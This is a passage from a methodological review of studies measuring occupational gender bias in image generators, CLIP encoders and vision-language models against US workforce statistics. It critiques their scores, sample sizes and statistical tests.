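| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% | 73.3% | 24 | +19.9% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 84% | 24% | 69.3% | 20 | +19.9% |
| FLUX1.1 pro and pro Ultra (each) | 100% | 80% | 28% | 69.3% | 20 | +13.9% |
| Wan 2.2 Flash | 100% | 80% | 32% | 70.7% | 21 | +7.8% |
| Wan 2.2 Plus | 92% | 88% | 24% | 68.0% | 19 | +7.0% |
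| Imagen 4 Fast | 88% | 60% | 24% | 57.3% | 8 | +0.6% |
| Titan Image Generator v2 | 75% | 60% | 20% | 48.5% | 6 | −14.3% |
| Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 37.5% | 48.6% | 14 | −58.5% |

Only Imagen 4, Titan and Nova Canvas have a more even overall split between men and women than Gen-4, yet Gen-4 has the largest amplification. It drew almost only men for men's jobs and almost only women for women's jobs, and the two cancel out in the total. Nova Canvas has nearly the same overall split and the lowest amplification. The overall share of men, which studies often report first, therefore indicates almost nothing about stereotyping by occupation.

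The amplification score also doesn't measure how strongly a model defaults to men. GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4 both score +25.6%, although GPT Image 1 drew men in 88% of the mixed professions and Imagen 4 in 44%. Gen-4 amplifies without a male default. Recraft V3 has a very strong male default, and its amplification score comes entirely from male-typed jobs, since it drew more men in female-typed jobs than the workforce has.

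Small differences in the scores mean very little. With 25 pictures in a group, one picture changes the combined score by about six points, and Grok 2 and FLUX1.1 pro differ by only one picture. Titan's results are even less reliable because it refused nine prompts, all for male-typed professions and mostly for authority figures. If it had drawn a man for each of the nine, its male-typed share would be 84% instead of 75%.

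Contreras rates Nova Canvas the fairest, using a score that measures closeness to an even gender split. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) discusses an even split as one of the rival standards. Nova Canvas matches the actual workforce only moderately well, showing 17 points fewer men in male-typed professions and 20 points more in female-typed ones. Contreras suggests that the generators differ because of their developers' choices, perhaps including software that rewrites prompts to diversify the results. This is plausible, but Contreras had access only to the outputs and can't confirm it.

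### Stable Diffusion against BLS figures

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested fewer occupations but generated many more images of each. They used four versions of Stable Diffusion to depict 20 occupations, with 100 images per occupation from each version, or 8,000 in total. They compared the results with Table 11 for 2023.

Women's share of the images was below their share of the workforce by an average of 20.4 percentage points in SD 3 Medium, the newest version tested, and by 27.1 to 31.2 points in the three older versions. The gap was larger in the ten female-typed jobs, at 26 to 46 points. Men appeared in 57.6% of all images of these jobs, compared with a workforce average of 19%. Women are 82% of social workers but made up 22% of those in SD 2.1's images.

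In the ten male-typed jobs, the shortage of women was 13 to 17 percentage points. Women were only about 20% of the workers in these jobs, so most of them were missing from the images. There were a few exceptions. For example, the older versions showed 12 to 20% women among pilots, compared with 9% in the workforce.

These results look much more like a male default than Contreras's results do. They also reveal a flaw in the relative amplification score. Applied to the group averages, the score is about +50% for male-typed jobs and −125% for female-typed ones, where a score below −100% means that the majority has switched from women to men. The combined score is −37%, so generators that draw men for most female-typed jobs would count as reducing gender bias.

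The exact percentages in Gupta and Brown call for some caution. They labeled the pictures with DeepFace, a program built mainly on real photographs, and one author checked just 50 of its labels, agreeing with 48. DeepFace labeled 40% of the nurses from the version called SDXL as men. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested SDXL and five other generators, and every nurse was a woman. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap this wide for the same generator and job is reason enough to have people label a larger sample. Classifier error probably doesn't explain the main result, since DeepFace would have to have mislabeled a large share of the women as men.

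Gupta and Brown also used GPT Image 1 to make 20 pictures for each of five jobs. Men made up 80% of the programmers in the pictures, close to the 78% in the workforce, and 70% of the firefighters, well below the 92% in the workforce. All the construction workers in the pictures were men. With only 20 pictures per job, these percentages could be off by 20 points either way.

### Direction and the wording of the prompt

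*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali, 2026) provides a test of direction. The researchers prompted Midjourney for one image of each of 67 occupations without mentioning gender. The images showed 55 men, 11 women and one person whose gender was unclear. The 2025 BLS table gives the percentage of women for eight of the 11 occupations shown as women. Seven of those eight are majority female, including nurses, dental hygienists and flight attendants. The exception is newscasters, at 41.1% women.

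The seven-out-of-eight agreement covers only the occupations that Midjourney drew as women. The study doesn't report how many majority-female occupations Midjourney drew as men, and most of the errors would be there, since 55 of the 67 pictures showed men. A generator that drew a woman only for "nurse" would score one out of one on this test, even though it missed every other majority-female occupation.

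Kamali and colleagues then described each job instead of naming it, for example "someone who helps people in hospital" instead of "a doctor". The share of men fell from 82.1% to 65.7%. Thirteen occupations, including firefighter and architect, changed from male to female, and two changed from female to male. So part of the male default seems to depend on the job title itself.

The word "someone" could also be responsible. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two newer generators for people without naming a job, 400 times for each of four wordings. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99.2% of the pictures of "a human being" but in only 27.5% of those of "someone". Midjourney may not react the same way, but rewording a prompt can change more than the job it describes.

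The other generator that Balestri tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, drew women in 93.7% of its pictures, while GPT Image 1.5 averaged 70.6% men over the four wordings. The prompts named no occupation, so these figures can't be compared with workforce shares, but they show that not all image generators default to men. A generator that defaults to women could show too many women in most occupations, and its pictures of nurses might match the workforce data only because of that default.

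### Single professions

Studies of a single profession can compare AI output with professional registers instead of survey estimates, and their results are mixed. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, 82% of the specialty doctors drawn by two generators were men, compared with 47% in England's National Health Service. Women were 21.6% of the lawyers shown by AI video tools, about half their actual share of 41.2%, according to LawNext's *AI Video Tools Depict Lawyers and Judges as Women at Far Lower* (2026). But in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, 69% of the generated eye doctors were men, close to the 73% in the US workforce.

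The least expected result comes from critical care, where women are 27.3% of the US attending physicians who treat adults. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* found 9.3% women in Midjourney's pictures, 19.7% in Stable Diffusion's and 78.3% in DALL-E 3's. In the Finnish study, however, DALL-E 3 showed women in only 3.2% of the pictures for balanced occupations. The prompts differed, and perhaps the version of DALL-E 3 or the software around it did too, so a result for the model may hold only for one way of using it.

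A study of one profession can test agreement in level but not in rank. If a generator draws too many male surgeons, it could be defaulting to men or amplifying the profession's existing male majority. Distinguishing the two requires data on jobs held mostly by women, as in the comparisons by Contreras and by Gupta and Brown.

### How the pictures show men and women

All of these tests count people by gender, so they don't work when the user specifies the gender, but the pictures can still portray men and women differently. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prompted four generators for "a man" and "a woman" in the same job, starting both pictures from the same random noise so that only the gender word differed. The men tended to be doing the work, while the women tended to pose for the camera. The average difference on a combined score for activity, gaze, framing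 and similar features was 0.42 to 0.83 standard deviations, depending on the generator.

The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it was larger for jobs in which few workers are women. A company that asks for pictures of equal numbers of male and female engineers will get them, but the difference in posture may still make the men look like the real engineers.

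## Association as similarity between images and job titles

To test a contrastive encoder such as CLIP for gender associations, researchers collect photographs of men and of women and use cosine similarity to measure how closely a job phrase such as "a photo of a nurse" matches each group. They use this method because the encoder doesn't generate images, so they can't count how many of its images of hairdressers, for example, show women.

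### The similarity score

The basic score is the phrase's mean similarity to the men's photographs minus its mean similarity to the women's. With $t$ for the phrase's vector, $m_1$ to $m_a$ for the men's photographs and $f_1$ to $f_b$ for the women's, it is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{a}\sum_{i=1}^{a}\cos(t,m_i)-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\cos(t,f_j)$$

A positive score means the phrase is closer to the photographs of men than to those of women. The table below shows the calculation for three jobs, using three photographs of each gender. The similarities are invented, but the workforce shares are the BLS figures for 2025.

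| Phrase | Similarity to three men | Similarity to three women | Score | Women in the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 (mean 0.25) | 0.22, 0.23, 0.24 (mean 0.23) | +0.02 | 5.1% |
| Librarian | 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 (mean 0.21) | 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 (mean 0.22) | −0.01 | 84.9% |
| Nurse | 0.22, 0.23, 0.24 (mean 0.23) | 0.25, 0.26, 0.27 (mean 0.26) | −0.03 | 87.3% |

The jobs rank in the same order by score as by gender share in the workforce, and the sign of each score matches the job's majority gender. Like the word scores, however, these scores aren't percentages. The nurse score is three times the librarian score, although the two workforces are almost equally female. Researchers can therefore compare the order and signs of the scores with the BLS shares, but not the sizes of the scores.

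Even direction is shaky, because it depends on a score of zero being neutral. All the vectors have length 1, so averaging the cosines gives the same result as averaging the photographs' vectors first:

$$S(t)=t\cdot(\bar m-\bar f)$$

The score measures how far the phrase points along the line from the average photograph of a woman to the average photograph of a man. Gender may not be the only thing that changes along that line. If the women in the collection smile more or are better lit, that difference affects every score. If it raised every phrase's similarity to the women by 0.025, the firefighter score would fall from +0.02 to −0.005. Firefighting would then be classified as female-associated, although the order of the three jobs would stay the same.

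Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, describe a remedy from earlier research, which is to subtract each photograph's similarity to a neutral prompt. In their own work they divide the score by the standard deviation of the cosines, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues did with words. The standardized score measures how cleanly a phrase separates the photographs of men from those of women. For the firefighter it is 0.02 / 0.0129, or about 1.55. With equal numbers of men and women, the limit is 2, which a phrase reaches if its similarity is the same for every photograph within each group but differs between the groups.

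Measured scores are small. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) reports CLIP scores averaging 0.0111 in size across 100 occupations, using the image-search photographs that Kay and colleagues collected. Telemarketer, chemist and housekeeper had some of the largest differences.

*Gender Bias in Multimodal Models* (Mandal, Little and Leavy, 2023) measured how similar ten job titles were to 1,260 photographs from searches for "man" and "woman" in nine world regions. A positive score meant that a title was more similar to the photographs of men, and a negative score that it was more similar to those of women. With the North American photographs, five traditionally male jobs, such as mechanic, averaged +0.018, and five traditionally female jobs, such as midwife, averaged −0.014. The male jobs were more similar to the photographs of men in every region, while the female jobs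 were more similar to those of women in seven regions and showed no difference in the other two.

The researchers compared the regions with an index of national gender equality instead of workforce shares, and concluded that CLIP showed the least gender difference for Europe and North America. But their summary measure adds up the similarities for all ten jobs before subtracting the total for women from the total for men. Higher similarity to men in one half of the list therefore cancels higher similarity to women in the other half, which is why North America scores low. If the two halves are scored separately, North America has the widest gap between male and female jobs of all nine regions, narrowly ahead of South Asia.

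### Faces and phrases

In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) calculated the score for four CLIP-type encoders. They used 150 short phrases about work and everyday activities and 220 face photographs, half perceived by an observer as men and half as women. They cropped the photographs to the face, which removed most of the clothing and background.

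The study uses two checks on chance. The first, a bootstrap, draws photographs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. For whole categories of work, the bootstrap redraws the phrases instead of the photographs. The second check, a label-swap null model, shuffles all the faces into two random groups and recalculates the scores. Gender no longer separates the groups, so the average size of these scores estimates what chance alone would produce.

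The real scores averaged 0.35 to 0.42 in magnitude, depending on the encoder, which is 1.84 to 2.00 times the chance level. This suggests that the encoders respond to some difference between the men's and women's faces, but not that the response depends on the job, because the ratio would also be well above 1 if every phrase matched the women's photographs better by the same amount.

The results by category should answer that question, but they have serious problems.

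| Category of work | Score | 95% interval | Leans toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | +1.180 | 0.097 to 0.080 | Men |
| Professional | +0.835 | −0.284 to 0.110 | Men |
| Physical | +0.297 | 0.034 to 0.208 | Men |
| Emotional | −0.178 | −0.674 to −0.104 | Women |
| Cognitive | −0.410 | −0.184 to −0.008 | Women |
| Technical | −0.898 | −0.012 to 0.080 | Women |

Five of the six intervals don't contain their own estimate, and the lower end of the interval for domestic work is above its upper end. A score of 1.18 is about a hundred times the average size of 0.0111 in the earlier work on CLIP. The researchers may have multiplied the cosines by 100, although their formula doesn't include this step. They also describe the phrases inconsistently, since a table lists 320 instead of 150.

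The directions of the category scores are just as puzzling. Domestic work, which includes "childcare provider", scores as the most male category and technical work as the most female. Yet for the encoder that associates technical work most strongly with women, the same paper lists "engineer" among the most male phrases. The scores are not evidence for or against a match with the workforce until someone recalculates them.

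Konavoor and colleagues used no workforce data. They write that the most gender-skewed phrases match real occupational imbalances, and BLS shares support this for the phrases that are easy to look up. Most firefighters are men, and most nurses and librarians are women. But these phrases come from the two ends of the list, so there could still be mismatches in the middle.

### CLIP's associations, pay and the share of women

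Girrbach and colleagues' review of earlier research summarizes a study that does use workforce figures. In *Multimodal Bias*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) used photographs from the same nine regions and had CLIP choose the best match for each from 100 job titles. CLIP most often chose chief executive officer, musician and hairdresser for men, and beautician, housekeeper and jewelry maker for women.

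The result for "hairdresser" is surprising for such a predominantly female occupation, but the method may explain it. Each photograph is assigned only its best-matching title, and "beautician" and "housekeeper" together accounted for 43% of the women's photographs. "Hairdresser" could match women quite well and still rank below "beautician" nearly every time.

For the comparison with the workforce, the researchers scored job titles using only CLIP's text encoder. They ran essentially the word test of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, this time subtracting each title's similarity to female words from its similarity to male words. They used the photographs only to help choose which titles to score.

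The scores, which are positive when a job leans toward men, correlated at −0.78 with the percentage of women in each job and at 0.68 with its median pay. CLIP's text encoder therefore linked jobs with more women to female words and better-paid jobs to male words. The US figures came from careers websites, Zippia for the share of women and Glassdoor for pay, rather than from BLS.

A correlation of −0.78 is strong, but Mandal and colleagues don't state how many job titles it covers. Their choice of titles may also have strengthened it. If CLIP clearly associated most of the titles with one gender, the gap between the male-associated and female-associated titles may account for much of the correlation, as in Contreras's study of image generators.

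The correlation with pay may not be a separate finding. Jobs with more women tend to pay less, so a score that tracks the share of women will also track pay to some extent. If pay and the share of women correlated at −0.87 across these titles, the share of women would account for the whole 0.68 correlation between the score and pay (−0.78 × −0.87 = 0.68). The paper doesn't report how pay and the share of women correlate, so it can't show that CLIP links high pay with men beyond what the gender balance of the jobs would predict.

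### Two scores that point in opposite directions

Hall and colleagues took two different scores from each encoder they tested, which makes their study useful even though the encoders are now several years old. Their VISOGENDER set has 690 photographs covering 23 occupations. For each occupation, 10 photographs show a worker with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, and 20 show a worker with another person, such as a doctor with a patient. Half of the workers in each occupation are men and half are women, as judged by the researchers.

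The first test is the choice between a caption with "his" and one with "her". Its resolution gap for an occupation $o$ is the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women:

$$\Delta(o)=RA_m(o)-RA_f(o)$$

A negative gap means that the encoder gets "her" right more often than "his". The second test is the ranking by a gender-neutral caption, which covers all the two-person photographs for an occupation. Bias@K describes the top $K$ of them:

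$$\text{Bias@}K=\frac{\text{men}-\text{women}}{K}$$

The score runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). CLIP's average of 0.16 for the top 10 means that about 5.8 of the 10 workers were men, although the candidates included equal numbers of men and women.

| Encoder | Gap, one person | Gap, two people | Bias@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.16 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | −0.07 | −0.37 | 0.08 |
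| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | −0.27 | −0.29 | 0.11 |
| DeCLIP | 0.06 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| SLIP | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| FILIP | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

With two people in the picture, four of the six encoders resolved "her" more accurately than "his", but all four favored men in retrieval. Hall and colleagues also shuffled the gender labels 3,000 times to see how much Bias@10 varies by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.0475. Bias@10 is more than two standard deviations above zero only for CLIP, DeCLIP and the smaller OpenCLIP, so the preference for men in retrieval is clear in just half of the encoders.

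The opposite signs don't contradict each other. Here is an invented example with one man and one woman:

| Caption | Male doctor | Female doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor and **his** patient | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| The doctor and **her** patient | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| The doctor and **their** patient | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The first test compares captions within a column. The caption with "her" scores higher in both columns, so the encoder classifies every woman correctly and every man incorrectly, for a gap of −1. The second test compares photographs within the bottom row, where the man's photograph ranks first. An encoder that gives the caption with "her" a higher score for any picture will have a negative gap regardless of what it has learned about doctors, but this bias does not affect retrieval.

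Hall and colleagues also tested CLIP with "his", "her" and "their" as the options. CLIP matched "their" to men more often than to women, by 12 percentage points in images with one person and 9 in images with two. This fits the retrieval result, since a gender-neutral caption that matches images of men better will also retrieve them first. Researchers who reported only the resolution gap might conclude that CLIP favors women at work, the opposite of what Bias@K alone would suggest.

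### What 23 occupations can show

The pattern across occupations could be better evidence of stereotypes than the average gap, which is weak evidence. Hall and colleagues correlated accuracy in each occupation with the percentage of men in it, taken mostly from the 2022 US figures. They tested CLIP and BLIP-2, a captioning model that predicts "his" or "her" as the next word. Where an occupation covered several official categories, they used an unweighted mean.

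| People in the picture | CLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Male worker, male client | −0.45 | 0.40 |
| Male worker, female client | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| Female worker, female client | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| Female worker, male client | −0.05 | −0.53 |

If a model relies on stereotypes, its accuracy should correlate positively with the percentage of men in an occupation when the worker is a man and negatively when the worker is a woman. The correlation has the expected sign in three of BLIP-2's four rows and two of CLIP's. CLIP's largest correlation has the opposite sign, since the model was less accurate about men in occupations where men are more common.

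With 23 occupations, a correlation must reach about ±0.41 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Three of the eight correlations do (−0.45, 0.42 and −0.53), but running eight tests makes it more likely that at least one will reach significance by chance. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by eight, raises the threshold to about ±0.55, which none of the correlations reaches. This correction is somewhat too strict here because the eight tests share the same occupations and aren't independent. Hall and colleagues describe −0.45 and −0.53 as not significant, which is true only with a correction of this kind. BLIP-2's −0.53 is suggestive, but testing it would require a new set of occupations.

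A sample of 23 occupations is too small for the nonsignificant results to show that the models ignore the workforce pattern. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would pass even the lower threshold only about 28% of the time. The true correlation would have to be about 0.56 for it to pass 80% of the time. For CLIP's −0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.37, which includes moderate relationships in either direction. A sample of this size can reveal a correlation as strong as GloVe's 0.90, but it will usually miss a weak one. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 reliably would take about 85 occupations.

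The photographs weaken the test further in two ways. Each accuracy figure for one occupation and one pairing comes from only five pictures, so its standard error can be as high as 22 percentage points, and this noise pulls correlations toward zero. The dataset also excludes any occupation without enough suitable pictures of every pairing. Plumbers were dropped because there weren't five suitable pictures of a female plumber with a male client. Balancing the photographs by gender therefore removed some of the most male-dominated jobs, where a stereotype should be easiest to see.

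Generated photographs can avoid this shortage. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (*Debiasing CLIP*, 2025) generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations and had three sizes of OpenCLIP identify the job. Accuracy for men and women differed by an average of 13 to 16 percentage points, and by 55 to 74 points in the ten worst occupations. The gaps were larger in male-dominated jobs. For example, OpenCLIP recognized male and female legal secretaries about equally well, but recognized male lawyers much more often than female ones.

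The full list of occupations would be long enough to detect even a fairly weak correlation with workforce shares, but Yeo and colleagues compared only the ten occupations with the largest gaps and a counterpart for each associated with the other gender. Choosing occupations by the size of their gap can create a trend that the full list wouldn't show. Lawyers also fit poorly with a simple link between the gap and workforce shares, since about 41% of US lawyers are women and many occupations are far more male.

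## Association as a change of answer when the person's gender is changed

Researchers can test a generative VLM by changing the gender of the person in a picture and checking whether the model's answer changes. The two pictures form a counterfactual pair, showing the same scene with a man and with a woman. The measure is the change in the probability that the model gives to a job title. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.50 for a man in scrubs beside a hospital bed, and 0.80 for a woman in the same scene. Only the gender has changed, so it accounts for the difference of 0.30.

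A similarity score comes from photographs of different men and women, whose clothes and surroundings may also differ. A counterfactual pair, which shows the same image with the person's gender changed, removes most of those differences. Editing can leave artifacts, however, and *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that even a shift in hue can affect a model's answers. Subtracting the result for one version from the result for the other also cancels any general preference for a job title, since a model that answers "nurse" too often does so for both versions.

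In a counterfactual test, the model is shown a person whose gender is visible and has to infer the job. The faceless-worker test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues reverses this by having the model guess the gender of a worker in a given job, so a general tendency to answer "male" could affect the results for every job. A model could label every faceless figure "male" and still give the same job titles to men and women when their gender is visible.

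### How GenderBias-VL builds its questions

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, built a large test of this kind from 248 occupations in BLS data. For each occupation and gender, ChatGPT wrote five prompts, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL made 20 pictures from each prompt. An editing program, InstructPix2Pix, then produced the counterfactuals from instructions such as "turn her into a male".

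Automatic filters removed pictures that didn't show exactly one person. They also removed a pair unless CLIP classified both the original and the edited version as showing the intended gender.

Each question offers two job titles that the researchers chose to be easy to confuse. They used BLS shares to classify occupations as male-dominated or female-dominated, with the dividing line at 50%, so the labels are unreliable for jobs near that line. They then used CLIP to pair similar jobs from opposite groups, such as chief executive and executive secretary. They set the minimum similarity to that of the least similar of five pairs known from earlier research, and allowed each job at most ten partners. This left 486 pairs covering 177 occupations, 85 male-dominated and 92 female-dominated.

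A typical question is "What is the female's occupation in this image?", with the two job titles as options. The counterfactual question uses the edited picture and replaces "female" with "male". The benchmark has 5,924 picture pairs. Most are used for several job pairs, so there are 34,581 question pairs, or about 71 per job pair.

The main version therefore changes the gender in both the picture and the question. Two other versions change only one of these. In the first, the picture changes but the question always refers to "the person". In the second, the person in the picture is grayed out and only the gendered word in the question changes. Across the 15 open models tested, the average effect was 3.4 percentage points with both changes, 3.2 with the picture alone and 2.7 with the word alone. Changing the word as well as the picture made little difference on average.

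### From probabilities to a pair score

For pictures of an occupation $o$, the bias is the average difference between the probability of the correct title for the man and for the woman:

$$b(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P(o\mid \text{man}_i)-P(o\mid \text{woman}_i)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of picture pairs. A positive value means that the title becomes more likely when the person is a man. (Xiao and colleagues write the formula separately for pictures that originally showed a man or a woman, but it comes to the same thing.) The score for a job pair combines the male-dominated occupation $o_m$ with the female-dominated occupation $o_f$:

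$$B=\frac{b(o_m)-b(o_f)}{2}$$

The table below works through one pair with invented probabilities.

| Pictures of | Correct title, man shown | Correct title, woman shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentists | 0.99 | 0.79 | +0.20 |
| Dental hygienists | 0.42 | 0.96 | −0.54 |

The pair score is (0.20 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.37, or 37 percentage points. The published score for dentists and dental hygienists is 37.32, the highest in the main version of the test. It equals the maximum for the model InternLM-XComposer2, so it is apparently one model's result, not an average.

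The workforce shares can help readers judge how large this number is. Women are 38.6% of US dentists and 95.0% of dental hygienists, so men are 61.4% and 5.0%. Based on the room and the instruments alone, a hypothetical observer might give the right job a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing a man multiplies the odds of "dentist" rather than "dental hygienist" by 61.4 / 5.0, or about 12.3, and seeing a woman multiplies them by 38.6 / 95.0, or about 0.41. For a picture of a dentist, the odds become about 111 to 1 for a man and 3.7 to 1 for a woman, which correspond to the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.79 in the table. The second row comes from the same calculation.

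If the pictures were that informative, an observer who used the workforce shares correctly would therefore score 37 points. If the pictures gave no hint of the job beyond the person's gender, the same observer would score 64. Without knowing how much else the pictures reveal, a researcher can't tell whether a score of 37 exaggerates the workforce's imbalance. Changing the answer with the person's gender does lower accuracy on this benchmark, where every job appears equally often with a man and a woman, so the observer would get most of the male hygienists wrong.

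Some of the other large effects also involve jobs that look alike. The score was 30.2 points for lawyer and legal secretary, where accuracy was 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If a picture of someone at a desk fits both titles, gender may be the most useful clue left. But the score for aircraft pilot and flight attendant was 25.4 points, with accuracy at 86.7%, so ambiguous pictures don't fully explain the effect.

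### Models that choose by position

Average effects were much smaller than these extremes. The table shows seven of the 15 models, and all effects come from the main version of the test.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy gap between option orders (points) | Average effect (points) | Largest effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 49.6% | 70.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 95.7 | 1.9 | 15.9 |
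| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 67.7% | 59.8 | 3.3 | 21.1 |
| RLHF-V | 72.3% | 15.1 | 7.0 | 27.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 77.5% | 14.1 | 4.1 | 19.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.6% | 8.8 | 6.5 | 34.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.3 | 37.3 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable. Accuracy and average effect do correlate at 0.86 across the 15 models, but the third column suggests that part of this correlation comes from models choosing answers by position. The researchers asked every question twice, with the options in both orders. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right nearly 100% of the time in one order and about 4% of the time in the other, so it was almost always choosing the same position. A model that hardly uses the picture can't respond much to the gender of the person in it, so the test failed to measure this model's bias, and its low score isn't evidence that it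 is fair.

### Agreement with the workforce, and its limits

To compare the models with BLS data, Xiao and colleagues averaged each occupation's bias over all its pairs. They left out Kosmos-2, which did worse than random guessing. For the other 14 models, the correlation with workforce shares averaged 0.68, and Kendall's tau averaged 0.56. A model with a tau of 0.56 ranks about 78% of occupation pairs in the same order as the workforce data. With 177 occupations, this agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

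The clearest exception is financial managers. They count as female-dominated because 53.7% are women, so all their partners in the benchmark are male-dominated. But in eight of their ten pairs, InstructBLIP associated "financial manager" with men more strongly than it did the partner job. In the other two, the partner was an industrial or engineering job. Since 53.7% is only slightly above half, some of these results could be small errors in ranking two nearly balanced jobs. But InstructBLIP also associated "financial analyst" with men more strongly than it did four female-dominated management jobs, so it may associate finance itself with men.

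This comparison is partly circular, because it uses BLS figures both to pair the jobs and to judge the result. However, a model that ignores gender would score zero for every job, and a model with reversed associations would have a negative correlation. The positive correlation is therefore evidence that the models' associations mostly run in the same direction as gender differences in the workforce.

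It is weaker evidence of anything finer than that. A job with 48% women is paired only with jobs that have more women, so a model that ranks jobs perfectly would tend to give it a male score. If the job were paired with "carpenter" instead, the same model would tend to give it a female score. The pairing therefore tends to split jobs near the middle into two groups with opposite signs.

Suppose a model gave +5 points to every male-dominated job and −5 to every female-dominated one. If workforce shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the model's scores would have a correlation of 0.87 with them, higher than the real models' 0.68. So a model could reach 0.68 without distinguishing a job with 5% women from one with 40%. A better test would choose pairs of jobs by similarity alone, including pairs where both jobs are male-dominated or both are female-dominated, and check whether the effect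 grows with the difference between the two workforce shares.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the associations come from the contrastive encoders that process the models' images. They gave two encoders the version of the test that changes only the picture, and compared the results with those of seven generative VLMs built on them. The correlation across job pairs averaged only 0.26. It was 0.00 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which chooses its answers by position, but 0.44 for InstructBLIP and 0.52 for InternLM-XComposer2, which answer far more accurately. The average therefore probably understates the encoder's influence, but testing CLIP is still a poor substitute for testing the model built on it.

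### Real photographs without job cues

In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used photographs of real people, which avoids editing artifacts. This study is separate from their annotations of LAION-400M. The men and women are different people, so the photographs aren't true counterfactual pairs. They instead tried to remove any sign of a job.

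Another model, InternVL2-40B, was given 204,671 photographs and asked whether a particular job was recognizable in each. This filter dropped every photograph for which the probability of "yes" was above 0.25. On a sample of 5,971 photographs, its decisions matched GPT-4V's 90% of the time. It removed about half of one collection. In three of the five sets of images, photographs of men were more likely to contain job cues than photographs of women, so without the filter, some of the measured gender effect could have come from uniforms and tools. Photographs of people in suits might still pass the filter, since a suit doesn't indicate one particular job.

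The final set had 2,500 photographs of men and 2,500 of women. The researchers tested 22 open models on the 40 occupations from WinoBias, with questions such as "Would carpenter be a better fit for this person?" The models could choose "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the order of the options varied. The score for an occupation is the average probability of "yes" for men minus the average for women. It measures perceived suitability for a job, which isn't quite the same as a guess about the person's actual job.

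Girrbach and colleagues count an occupation as biased if the difference is significant at p < 0.001. With 500 men and 500 women in each set of images, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to reach that level. Three of the InternVL2 models showed bias by this measure for more than 80% of occupations, while most of the LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM models did so for less than 40%.

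The paper matched the 40 occupations to BLS figures for 2023 and calculated rank correlations. These were above 0.7 for models in the InternVL2 and Bunny series, and lower but still positive for those in the LLaVA-1.5 series. This comparison avoids one problem in GenderBias-VL, because each question names a single occupation and BLS data aren't used to choose a competing one. The paper doesn't make clear which measure it correlated with workforce shares. The text uses the size of the gender difference, while a caption describes a count of image sets with a significant difference.

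The paper also lists the occupations that lean the same way across all the series of models, 10 toward women and 18 toward men. The table shows the occupations that Girrbach and colleagues discuss as exceptions or borderline cases. It omits one of these, analysts, which is 46.1% women and leans toward men.

| Occupation | Models lean toward | Women in the workforce, 2023 | BLS category used |
|---|---|---|---|
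| Designer | Women | 55.7% | Floral, graphic, interior and other designers |
| Salesperson | Women | 48.1% | Retail and parts salespersons |
| Attendant | Women | 43.9% | Flight, parking, dining room and other attendants |
| Cook | Women | 39.8% | Cooks |
| Accountant and auditor | Men | 57.0% | Accountants and auditors |
| Cleaner | Men | 88.4% | Maids and housekeeping cleaners |

Designers are hardly an exception, since a small majority are women. Whether "attendant" is an exception depends on the mix of jobs it covers, and the models may associate the word with flight attendants, who are mostly women. Cooks are harder to explain. The models may associate cooks with home cooking, but the study can't test this.

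The result for "cleaner" probably reflects the ambiguity between maids and janitors again. If "cleaner" were matched to janitors, who are 38.7% women, the male lean would agree with the workforce data. "Housekeeper" clearly belongs with maids, but it is matched to all building and grounds maintenance workers, a group that is 42.1% women and includes landscapers.

Girrbach and colleagues conclude that when models show occupational gender bias, it replicates real imbalances. Of the 28 occupations with a consistent lean, 22 lean toward the majority gender in the BLS data. But while all ten occupations with under 30% women lean toward men, only five of the ten with over 70% women lean toward women. Of the other five, cleaners lean toward men, and sewers, assistants, clerks and teachers have no consistent lean. A correlation over all 40 occupations does not show this difference.

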